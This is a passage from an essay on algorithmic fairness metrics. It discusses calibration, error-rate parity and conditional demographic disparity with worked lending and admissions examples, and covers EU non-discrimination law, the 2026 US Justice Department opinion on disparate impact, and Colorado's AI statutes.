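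| Predicted tails, among coins that land heads | 10% | 40% |
| Landed heads, among those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |

Hedden tests eleven criteria from the literature, and this predictor passes only calibration. It fails the other ten, including demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. If the predictor is perfectly fair, fairness cannot require any of the ten. The base rates are equal here, so unequal base rates are not the only reason metrics fail. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50-50.

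Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the example leaves out how real predictions work. Someone could find a coin's label by tossing that coin a thousand times, but a court can't release the same defendant a thousand times. Real predictions rely on other people's records. For example, researchers estimate a 50-year-old's risk of dying of cancer within ten years by following 1,000 other 50-year-olds and counting the deaths. Viganò and colleagues think that judging a person this way conflicts with that person's right to be treated as an individual. Fairness may then require extra protection against misclassification, such as equalised odds.

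Hedden anticipated part of this objection. In a second version of his case, the predictor forecasts real behaviour, such as loan default, from any features, and only the room assignments are random. The same ten criteria can still fail, even though nobody is worse off because of their room. But this version assumes that each score is the person's true probability, and a lender that learns from other borrowers can't know that probability. So Hedden has not ruled out error-rate metrics for ordinary lending, though Viganò and colleagues have not shown that fairness requires one.

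Hedden's coin example only rules out the alternatives to calibration. In the numbers he uses, no score occurs in both rooms, so the example doesn't test whether equal scores should mean the same thing in each. He argues for calibration separately and much more briefly, on the grounds that relying on a score that means different things in different groups seems to amount to treating individuals differently because of their group.

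Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everybody belongs to many groups. Suppose 100 applicants in group A have a score of 0.3 and 30 of them default, as calibration requires. If 20 of the 50 men default and 10 of the 50 women do, the men's risk is 40% and the women's is 20%, and it is unclear why a woman in this group should accept that her score "means" 30%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem: a person fits many categories, each with its own statistics, and something has to determine which one applies. COMPAS had the same defect, since its scores were roughly calibrated by race but not by sex.

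An imperfect predictor can't be calibrated for every possible group, because one can always define a group that contains only the people it gets wrong. Hu thinks the same problem affects the other group metrics when their supporters use them to make claims about individuals. An examiner can still check calibration for a chosen list of groups, but passing the check doesn't establish what any one person's score means.

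### One cut-off, different error rates

The difference between Hedden's rooms illustrates a general argument against error-rate metrics. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) develops this argument in detail. Two groups will almost always have different risk distributions, meaning different numbers of members at each level of risk, so their error rates will differ even if a lender applies the same cut-off to everyone.

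The loan example can show this. Suppose the lender earns $200 on each repaid loan and loses $300 on each default. It gains on average from lending to someone with default risk r if

200 × (1 − r) > 300 × r

which means r < 0.4. So it refuses everybody whose risk is above 40%, whatever their group. Suppose the applicants' true risks are these:

| Risk of default | Group A | Group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
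| 80% | 500 | 200 | Refused |
| 20% | 500 | 0 | Approved |
| 5% | 0 | 800 | Approved |

These risks produce exactly the same results as the loan tool, including false positive rates of 20% in group A and 5% in group B, even though the lender held every applicant to one standard.

The detailed scores of 80%, 20% and 5% are also calibrated, even though the tool failed calibration when "flagged" and "cleared" were its only scores. In an earlier version of the paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) warn against testing calibration on such coarse categories. An examiner therefore needs both the decisions and the scores behind them.

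The same results could come from a lender that discriminates. Suppose 100 of the people refused in group A had a 30% risk of default, and the other 400 had a 92.5% risk. In group B, suppose the lender approved 100 people with the same 30% risk, along with 700 whose risk was about 1.4%. Every count in the original table stays the same, but this lender refuses people in group A whom it would have approved in group B. Discrimination happens at the margin, where the lender decides borderline cases, but error rates average over everyone, including people far from the cut-off. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Checking predictive parity doesn't reveal the difference either, since 80% of the people flagged default in both groups under both lenders.

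Corbett-Davies and colleagues use survey data on about 15,000 American adults to test a proposed rule that doctors should screen anyone with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than white Americans (9%), and the rule would screen 81% of the first group and 69% of the second. Among people without diabetes, it would screen 79% and 67%. To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would then miss a useful test, and some white Americans would have one that wasn't worth the trouble. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that, for almost every set of smooth risk distributions, the best single threshold violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

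Diabetes screening is a favourable case for this argument because most of the burdens and benefits fall on the patient. A lender's cut-off protects the lender and a judge's protects the public, so the people they disadvantage have less reason to accept these cut-offs as the best policy for them.

The argument also weakens Hardt, Price and Srebro's claim that equalised odds gives developers a motive to collect better data on the group their model serves badly. A higher false positive rate need not mean worse data. Corbett-Davies and Goel built a model of violent reoffending from the Broward County records. It ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, even though the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then replaced the scores of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants with their average.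 When the false positive rates became equal, the ranking for Black defendants was right only 57% of the time, barely better than chance. A developer required to equalise this one rate could therefore comply by making the model worse.

### What a calibrated score can hide

Calibration has a similar weakness, which Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate with a hypothetical bank that wants to avoid Black customers. Suppose Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in postcodes with more defaults. The bank scores applicants by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated by race, yet it can use them to refuse nearly all Black applicants, including many who would have qualified under a fuller assessment. The method resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

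The invented lender could do this to group A by giving all 1,000 applicants a score of 0.5. Half of them would default, so the score is calibrated. It is above the 40% cut-off, so the lender refuses everyone, including the 500 people whose risk is only 20%. Developers can produce the same result by accident if they leave out information that matters for one group.

Calibration even leaves a lender room to equalise error rates. The random repair in the first section refused 320 people in group B, half of whom would have defaulted. If the lender scores those 320 people at 50% and the other 680 at 5.9%, the scores are calibrated. With group A's scores unchanged, the single 40% cut-off now gives both groups a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80%. But 128 of the people scored at 50% got that score only because of a random draw, and the lender's own information puts their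 risk at 5%. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) works out when such scores exist and how to find the most accurate one. Applied to COMPAS, the method removed the disparity in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because predictive parity at the cut-off still fails.

Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness. This concession matters more for enforcement than for philosophy, because a bank that redlined in this way would pass a test of calibration alone. An examiner would also have to check whether the lender ignored useful information.

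### Error rates and the cost of mistakes

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration and predictive parity measure the wrong thing, because they concern what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what we do. In one of Hellman's examples, a family finds a bat in the house with their baby. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but treats her anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than wrongly awarding damages.

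The balance between false positives and false negatives therefore reflects how much weight a system gives to each mistake. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. In the loan example, the lender wrongly refuses 20% of group A's repayers and wrongly approves 20% of its defaulters, a ratio of 1. In group B the rates are 5% and 20%, a ratio of 0.25. The lender seems to worry much more about turning away a good customer from group B than one from group A.

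Hellman, citing Corbett-Davies and Goel, acknowledges that this appearance can mislead. A rule for balancing mistakes applies to people with equally strong evidence against them, but a group's error rates also include people with much stronger or weaker evidence against them. For example, the lender with a single cut-off weighs a lost customer at $200 and a default at $300 in both groups, yet the ratios are still 1 and 0.25.

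So Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. They should prompt an investigation into two possibilities. The data may be biased, for instance if the police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones for the same conduct. Or the data may be accurate but record an earlier wrong. Suppose people who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that keeps them in prison for that reason adds to the harm somebody else did to them, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. Software can calculate the ratios and flag unequal ones, but it can't tell from them whether either explanation is true. Hellman gives the ratios a more modest and more defensible role than ProPublica gave error rates.

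Hellman also doubts that unequal accuracy is unfair in itself. Suppose an exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Whether men as a group have a complaint depends on whether the errors raise or lower their marks.

### Miscalibration in ordinary hiring

Lippert-Rasmussen's *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* uses a hiring example to test calibration against common opinion. A committee assesses 500 men and 500 women. Past discrimination has kept women from gaining the necessary experience, so 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. The committee ignores sex and correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones.

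| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Truly qualified, among those judged qualified | 84% | 27% |

An investigator who sent this committee identical applications under men's and women's names would find no bias. Yet 84% of the men it judges "qualified" are qualified, compared with 27% of the women. Few people would say this makes the committee unfair to men. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that if miscalibration isn't unfair in hiring, it is hard to see why it should be unfair in a risk score for sentencing. He considers several possible differences, such as the use of a machine or that punishment harms people while a job benefits them, and finds that none explains why miscalibration would be unfair only in sentencing. Even if the committee gave every man five extra points, it might still be miscalibrated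 in the same direction, and men could then claim to be victims of a process that favoured them.

Lippert-Rasmussen also responds to the philosopher Robert Long, who had argued that a high false positive rate among Black defendants gives no individual grounds for complaint, because a white defendant with the same record would have received the same score. He replies that an unqualified man in his own example would likewise have had the same 10% chance of being passed if he had been a woman. If Long's argument shows that fairness doesn't require equal error rates, then it also shows that fairness doesn't require calibration.

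Hedden could partly answer this example. The committee gives verdicts, not probabilities, so the table shows a failure of predictive parity, which Hedden had already rejected as a requirement. But the example is also a problem for calibration. If the committee turned its verdicts into calibrated scores without any further information, it would have to give a man it judged qualified a score of 0.84 and a woman with the same application 0.27, which most people would call sex discrimination.

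Hedden discusses a similar case, in which the coins have no labels but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. Scores can then be calibrated only if they depend on the room. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration, even though this means taking group membership into account. Lippert-Rasmussen's example makes that choice hard to accept for hiring, but it seems sensible in diabetes screening, where using race helps doctors find the people who need a test. A metric that gives acceptable results in only one of these settings is a poor candidate for a universal standard.

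### Predictions, decisions or effects

These writers disagree partly because they apply fairness to different things. Hedden applies it to predictions. He argues that a prediction can be fair even if someone uses it unjustly or society was already unjust, and that the best remedy may be to change something other than the prediction. He compares this to a city whose rush-hour charge for drivers falls heavily on poorer people. The city can keep the charge and cut their taxes. A lender could likewise keep an accurate score and set different cut-offs for different groups. Hedden grants that such remedies may be politically impossible, and that there may then be good reason to change even a fair algorithm.

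Hellman asks about decisions, as do Corbett-Davies and Goel when they recommend one cut-off for everyone. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of bias favor the decision-maker, because under them a decision is biased only if it departs from maximum profit. The 40% cut-off in the loan example fits this description, since it was calculated only from the lender's $200 and $300 and left out what a refused applicant loses. Kasy would judge automated decisions by how they change the distribution of welfare, both between and within groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel partly agree. They note that a bank's best cut-off may differ from society's, and that separate lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

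The metrics are at best indirect evidence about welfare. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) shows that statistical fairness and welfare-based fairness are disconnected in theory. Under certain conditions, though, equal error rates coincide with one welfare standard, which the paper calls envy freeness, and predictive parity coincides with another, prejudice freeness. Anyone choosing between the metrics would then first have to choose between the two standards and have evidence that the conditions hold.

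Agreeing on whether to regulate predictions, decisions or effects would settle the dispute and determine what an examiner needs. Software can check the calibration of predictions from stored scores and outcomes, once somebody has listed the groups. An examiner checking decisions has to find out whether equally risky people received the same answer. That takes an independent estimate of risk, because the redlining bank would look consistent when judged by its own scores. An examiner checking effects has to follow people after the decision. Under the risks assumed above, the loan tool passes the first two tests, but the lender's files don't show what happened to the 100 people in group A who would have repaid but didn't get the loan.

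## The case that fairness has to be judged in context

Some lawyers and computer scientists doubt that anyone should set one standard of fairness in advance, whether for predictions, decisions or effects. They think software can supply evidence of unfairness, but a court or another accountable body has to decide what is unfair in each case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, base this argument on European Union non-discrimination law.

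### What European courts decide case by case

EU law separates direct discrimination, which is worse treatment because of a protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage". Wachter and colleagues expect most cases about automated systems to involve indirect discrimination. The claimant must first show that a rule harms a protected group disproportionately compared with others in a similar situation. The burden of proof then moves to the organisation, which can justify the rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means. The legislation leaves much open at each step.

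The right comparison group depends on whom the rule applies to. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected figures showing that most part-time workers in Berlin were women, because the disputed rule applied to all of Germany. In another case, figures for Bavaria alone were enough, because the rule covered only Bavarian civil servants. Online systems make the comparison group harder to choose. For a job that Amazon advertises online, a court might compare everyone who could have seen the advertisement, everyone who applied, or only the qualified applicants.

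The Court also has no fixed threshold for disadvantage. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a British requirement of two years' employment to claim unfair dismissal, and the Court did not consider that gap large enough. In *Gerster*, it presumed discrimination because 87% of the part-time workers subject to a promotion rule were women. The Court has said that the "best approach" is to compare the shares of men and women who meet a rule and who fail it, but it often looks at only one side of that comparison. A smaller gap can count if it has persisted for years. Sometimes the Court needs no figures. In *Schnorbus*, it held that a preference for job applicants who had done military service plainly disadvantaged women, since Germany conscripted only men.

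How much justification a disparity needs also depends on context. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) discusses *YS v NK*, a challenge to a cut in large pensions that fell mainly on older men. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, reasoned that the cut affected mainly men because they had earned more and held more of the senior posts. Because it did not deepen inequality between the sexes, it needed less justification. By the same reasoning, an equally large gap at women's expense could need more. A metric that treats the two groups symmetrically gives the same number in both situations. A developer who asks what value of a fairness metric would satisfy EU law will therefore usually be told that it depends on the context.

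Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as deliberate. It lets national courts consider local history and politics, and they argue that only judges, legislators and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to set thresholds. A developer who writes a threshold into code makes that decision without the authority to do so.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues still want software to serve as an "early warning system" that gives judges the same standard figures to interpret in every case. Their proposed baseline starts by comparing the protected group's share of the people who get the unfavourable decision with its share of the people who get the favourable one. Demographic disparity exists when the first share is larger. In the loan example, group A makes up 71% of refused applicants (500 of 700) but 38% of approved ones (500 of 1,300).

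Conditional demographic disparity makes the same comparison among people who share some attribute R, such as income or qualifications:

D_R > F_R

A hypothetical example shows the difference this can make. A university with two departments receives 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women. The first department gets 80% of the men's applications, and the second gets 80% of the women's.

| | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's share of admissions | Women's share of rejections |
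|---|---|---|---|---|
| First department | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 20% | 20% |
| Second department | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 80% | 80% |
| Whole university | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 30% | 59% |

Across the university, women's admission rate is less than half of men's. Within each department there is no disparity at all.

Something similar happened at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Statisticians have studied the case since 1975. In public figures for six departments, women made up 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. When Wachter and colleagues averaged the departments' figures, giving more weight to departments with more applicants, women made up 42% of admissions and 40% of rejections, a small difference in their favour.

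The statistic also protects minorities better than the majority test, which Wachter and colleagues detect in some of the Court's rulings and which requires the protected group to form a majority of those harmed. Suppose a firm has 100 white and 10 Black employees, and a new policy harms all 10 Black employees. The firm could pass the majority test by also harming 10 white employees, because Black employees would then be only half of those harmed. To remove the demographic disparity, it would have to harm all 100 white employees.

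Like demographic parity, the statistic doesn't require ground truth, but it does require data on protected attributes, which EU law restricts. It can also mislead if an auditor searches every combination of attributes, because some gaps will appear by chance. Wachter and colleagues recommend combining the results across subgroups, unless there was already reason to suspect bias against a particular one. They also recommend reporting the size of the gap, since even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant over millions of decisions.

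### Who decides whether department is a legitimate factor

The arithmetic can't settle whether the university should be allowed to condition on department. The university could say that applicants chose where to apply and that each department treated men and women alike. A claimant could reply that schools steer girls away from the first department's subject, or that the university distributes its places unfairly. Each department receives 1,000 applications, but the university gives 500 places to the first and 100 to the second. If it gave each department 300, both would admit 30% of applicants, and men and women would have the same overall admission rate. The whole gap therefore depends on a decision about places that the conditional statistic takes as given. The university may have a good reason for that decision, such as a shortage of engineers, but someone has to judge whether it is good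 enough.

Wachter and colleagues leave that judgement to the courts. If developers made it, they could pick whichever factor makes the gap disappear. The redlining bank in the previous section, which scored people by postcode alone, would show no disparity if it could condition on postcode. Publishing the chosen factor next to the figures would at least let other people object. A court should also see the unconditional figures.

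Newer methods are more powerful, but auditors still have to decide which features are relevant to the task. Ferrara, for example, proposes a test of whether group membership still helps to explain people's positions in a ranking after accounting for many of these features at once. An auditor can run the test without seeing the scoring formula.

### Metrics that preserve inequality

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a fairness metric "bias preserving" if a perfect predictor, one that reproduces every recorded outcome, would always pass it. They count 13 of the 20 metrics in a 2018 review as bias preserving, including equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration. A perfect predictor can fail demographic parity, conditional demographic parity and counterfactual fairness. They call these metrics "bias transforming" because using them exposes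 existing inequality and requires people to decide how much of it the system may keep.

Suppose a firm trains a hiring tool on the decisions of managers who favoured men. If the tool reproduces those decisions exactly, it satisfies equalised odds. This is because equalised odds is mathematically a form of conditional demographic parity, with the recorded outcome as the conditioning factor. A firm that adopts equalised odds here has therefore accepted the managers' decisions as a legitimate factor, perhaps without noticing.

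A public example came in 2020, when the pandemic stopped school-leaving exams in England and the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades. It fitted the grades to each school's past results, so strong students at schools with weak records received lower marks than they deserved. This disproportionately affected ethnic minority students. Wachter and colleagues argue that the algorithm worked as designed. After a public outcry, students' marks rose to match their teachers' predictions, but this did not address the unequal schooling behind the schools' past results.

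They also conclude that an organisation using a bias-preserving metric to make decisions in a field with known inequality should expect to have to justify that choice in an EU court. This may be difficult, because a practice counts as necessary only if no less harmful alternative would achieve the same aim, and a bias-transforming metric could be one. They recommend using both kinds of metric when the aim is only to diagnose bias.

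This distinction is most convincing when the recorded outcome is someone's opinion, as in hiring. Loan default is a harder case, because a perfect predictor would refuse 50% of group A and 20% of group B, but everyone it refused would have defaulted. Wachter and colleagues accept that blindly enforcing demographic parity in lending could push more people in a disadvantaged group into bankruptcy. A bias-transforming metric can also hide inequality. The invented university satisfies conditional demographic parity even though the way it distributes places keeps most women out. Defending the factor a metric depends on therefore matters more than choosing a metric from the right category.

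### What a model leaves out

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst and co-authors, makes a broader objection. Developers draw a boundary around a problem when they choose a model's inputs, its outcome and a measure of success, and any claim that the model is fair covers only what lies inside that boundary. For example, a risk score may satisfy a fairness metric, but judges decide who goes to jail, and they may follow the score for some defendants and overrule it for others. A tool that suits one court may not suit another, and introducing it can change how people in the court behave. The paper also argues that no formula captures all of fairness, because fairness depends partly on procedure and remains open to dispute, and that the best solution sometimes doesn't involve software.

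### Changing the institution instead of the metric

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) argues that the conflict between metrics looks so serious because researchers study one decision in isolation. Green imagines a pretrial risk tool that never makes a mistake, which would satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute. But past and present discrimination has left Black Americans in conditions that raise their risk of offending, so courts that relied on the tool would still jail a larger share of Black defendants. Detention before trial also makes conviction more likely and reduces later employment, which adds to the original disadvantage.

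Green proposes two remedies outside the tool. The first is to reduce differences between groups before anyone makes a decision, and the second is to reduce the harm an unfavourable decision causes. In American college admissions, the first would mean distributing school resources more equally, and the second would mean creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree. For pretrial detention, the second would mean asking whether courts should jail people for their predicted risk at all. Kleinberg and colleagues value algorithms for making trade-offs explicit, but Green objects that they treat release and detention as the only options.

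Equal base rates would allow an imperfect tool to satisfy both sides' metrics, but would not guarantee it. Hedden's two rooms had the same base rate, and the predictor still failed equalised odds and predictive parity. Green's remedies are also beyond most lenders' power and would take years. They are a good reason not to treat a passing score as proof of justice, but an examiner still has to decide what to do about the tools already in use.

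In a 2026 thesis, Ferrara also calls for a structural approach, but in a narrower sense that concerns networks and rankings, where a system's recommendations affect people other than the user. A navigation app that gives every driver an efficient route may still draw passing customers away from businesses in certain neighbourhoods. An audit of single recommendations would miss this, so Ferrara treats fairness as a property of the whole system. Engineers can do more about this kind of structure than about unequal schools, because they can redesign the recommendations.

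### The need for a rule that developers can test in advance

Case-by-case judgement protects only the people whose cases reach a judge. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that victims of automated discrimination may never find out about it. In their second paper, they cite the legal scholar Sandra Fredman, who criticises complaint-based systems because litigation is slow, it is expensive, and claimants struggle to obtain evidence.

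The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how long this can take. The tax administration used a risk model that counted Dutch citizenship as a factor, and over about a decade officials wrongly accused parents of fraud. Parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Weerts and colleagues also describe the complaint of a Dutch student whose online exam software often failed to recognise her face, apparently because of her dark skin. Unlike the parents, who could not see their risk scores, she could see the software failing. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted her experience, together with research on face recognition, as enough to shift the burden of proof to her university.

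Courts are also inconsistent. The European Court of Justice refused to treat country of birth as a stand-in for ethnic origin when a Danish lender asked customers born outside the EU for extra identification. Sweden's Labour Court accepted that a Swedish-language requirement could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, though it found the requirement justified. Wachter and colleagues concede that this uncertainty helps would-be discriminators, who can choose a metric that makes them look fair. It also leaves honest developers without a definite standard to test against before release.

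Their proposal only partly solves this problem, because it standardises the statistic but leaves the conditioning factors and thresholds to the courts. A regulator could go further by listing the permitted factors for each sector and setting a gap above which a firm must justify itself. The American four-fifths rule already works roughly like this, since a gap beyond its threshold is evidence that an employer can rebut. Because a fixed ratio is unreliable for small groups, a regulator could instead use the tests Ferrara proposes, which adapt to a group's size and report the smallest gap detectable in the data. A firm with very few applicants from one group would then learn that it had too little data instead of receiving a pass.

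Such a trigger is compatible with the view that no single threshold amounts to legal compliance, because crossing it would only begin the inquiry that Weerts and colleagues want, into "why a particular distribution of burdens and benefits is right". Some firms would have to explain harmless gaps, and some harmful gaps would be too small to trigger an inquiry. That is probably better than leaving most systems unexamined until somebody complains.

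## The case that group-based standards are themselves discriminatory

A regulator that makes firms explain gaps between groups assumes that such gaps need explaining. Some American lawyers reject that assumption, and since 2025 the federal government has sided with them. They hold that fairness means judging each person without regard to race, sex or any other protected attribute. On this view, a company that uses software to equalise results between groups is discriminating, even if its motives are good.

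The loan example in the first section supports this view. To equalise error rates, the lender refused 128 randomly chosen group B applicants whom its tool had cleared, about 122 of whom would have repaid. It approved every group A applicant whom the tool cleared, so the 128 were refused loans because of their group.

People who hold this view can accept that a postcode may stand in for race, and they would call it discrimination if a lender chose postcodes in order to keep a group out. They object to holding a company liable for a gap between groups that it did not intend.

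### The Justice Department's argument

The fullest official version of the argument is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The Office, part of the Justice Department, gives legal advice to federal agencies. It issued the opinion on 9 June at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Office concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact, including the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, is unconstitutional.

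The argument starts from the Constitution, which guarantees equal treatment by government but not equal results. Title VII likewise prohibits decisions made "because of" race. The Supreme Court went further in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both disadvantaged Black workers. The Court held the requirements unlawful regardless of the company's intent, and in 1991 Congress wrote this rule, known as disparate impact, into Title VII.

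The Office's main objection is that employers who are liable for disparities have a reason to hire by race to avoid them, since nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another. The opinion's chief example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that the city had violated Title VII's ban on disparate treatment. The Office reasons that if government may not discriminate by race, it may not push employers to do so either.

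The Office would keep disparate impact, but only as a way to expose employers who probably discriminated on purpose. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court narrowed a similar test in the Voting Rights Act. To make Title VII consistent with that decision, the Office proposes three changes to what each side must prove.

| | 1978 guidelines | Office of Legal Counsel |
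|---|---|---|
| Cause of the disparity | Employer works out which part of its hiring process produces it | Claimant proves that one specific practice produces it |
| Justification | Employer validates the procedure with a technical study | Employer shows that the practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose |
| Alternatives | Employer with two equally valid procedures should use the one with less impact | Claimant proves that an alternative has less impact, works as well and costs no more |

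The most important change is to how employers must justify their practices. The Office would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are related to the job, and would hold employers liable only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. The Office complains that the guidelines list 34 "essential" items for documenting just one type of validation study.

Almost any AI screener could meet the lower standard. Machine learning picks inputs that correlate with the outcome it predicts, so an employer who trained a screener on performance reviews could nearly always show some connection to the job.

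Causation is harder to predict. A screener may combine hundreds of inputs, and a claimant might be unable to say which one caused the disparity. Title VII allows her to treat a process as a single practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. She would still have to show that the disparity came from the screener rather than from something else, such as the mix of people who applied.

The stricter rule on alternatives would defeat many claims based on model multiplicity. Suppose it applied to lending. The less discriminatory loan model from the second section raised the ratio of approval rates from 0.63 to 0.82. Assuming, as before, that the lender gains $200 on a repaid loan and loses $300 on a default, this model makes $186,000 and the original makes $190,000. A claimant who proposed the alternative would lose because it makes about 2% less profit.

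The opinion also contains a tension that affects anyone who compares models by their results for each group. The Office accepts that an employer who refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparity invites suspicion of discrimination. But it holds that a neutral change made to alter racial balance is intentional discrimination against the group that loses by it. The alternative loan model cuts group B's approval rate from 80% to 76%. Even if the model cost nothing, an employer in the lender's position could fear a claim whether it adopted or refused the model.

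### An opinion, a statute and a court ruling

The opinion is one step in a policy change that began with President Trump's executive order of April 2025. The order directed the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it was removing disparate impact from its own rules for organisations that receive federal money. The department says the June opinion helps implement the April order.

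The EEOC has acted on the new policy in stages. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on job applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The administration also wants to end the annual reports in which large employers count their staff by race and sex. The 1978 guidelines were still in force on the date of the opinion. Law360 describes a proposed rescission, almost certainly of those guidelines, that had reached White House review.

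The four-fifths rule remains in effect until the EEOC completes that process. Repealing it would not change Title VII, which contains no numerical threshold. The statute would still prohibit disparate impact, and claimants could still show a judge the ratio of selection rates as evidence.

The opinion can't change the statute, because only Congress can repeal the 1991 provisions and only a court can strike them down. Reed Smith's *DOJ Shifts Stance on Disparate Impact*, a law firm's briefing, notes that courts don't have to follow the Office. Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies the opinion binds. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all of them, whereas Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC.

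Workers must first bring a Title VII complaint to the EEOC, and CBS News expects those complaints to have a harder time succeeding. Workers can still sue their employers themselves afterward. The opinion does not cover age discrimination, the basis of a major claim against the hiring-software company Workday.

The Supreme Court may eventually agree with the Office, and *Callais* makes that more likely. But much of the constitutional argument comes from a separate opinion in *Ricci* by one justice, Antonin Scalia, and the majority in that case left the question open. In 2015 the Court extended disparate impact to housing, although it warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions.

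### Whether a screen measures what the job requires

Defenders of disparate impact deny that it requires equal results. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC before the change of policy, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the legal question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" On this account, a gap between groups only starts the inquiry, and an employer can usually keep a test that predicts good work.

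The National Women’s Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel’s Opinion on the “Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability”* lists practices that can exclude people who could do the job, including unnecessary degree requirements, AI résumé reviews and limits on how far an applicant lives from work. Suppose a firm's software rejects everyone who lives more than ten miles away, even though distance doesn't affect how well people work or how long they stay. The rule may reject applicants from one racial group at the highest rate, but it also rejects good workers from every other group. If a disparate impact claim forces the firm to drop the rule, nobody loses a job because of race.

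The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much proof an employer should have to produce. If an employer can show cheaply that its test works, it has no reason to hire by race. If the proof takes an expensive study and years of litigation, hiring by race to even out the figures may be cheaper, and then the Office's worry is reasonable. Software could lower the cost of proof, since an employer that scores applicants by computer already has the scores and can compare them with later performance, at least for the people it hired. The Office could have recommended simpler studies, but it chose to reduce what employers have to prove, which would also protect screens that barely work.

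Its focus on intent also suits AI badly. A screener has no motives, and an employer that bought one from a vendor may not know that it disadvantages anybody. Burrows warns that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Under the Office's approach, an employer that never checked for disparities would be in a strong position, because it is hard to infer a purpose from a gap the employer didn't know about.

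### Colorado's two laws

The same dispute has reached laws written specifically for AI. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state AI law, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", including unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. The law never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

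The new law is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care and public services, with some exemptions. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and gives individuals procedural rights:

- The company must tell people that it uses such software. After an unfavourable decision, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played.
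- People can correct factual errors in their data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overrule the decision and must not simply default to the software's output.
- Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first.

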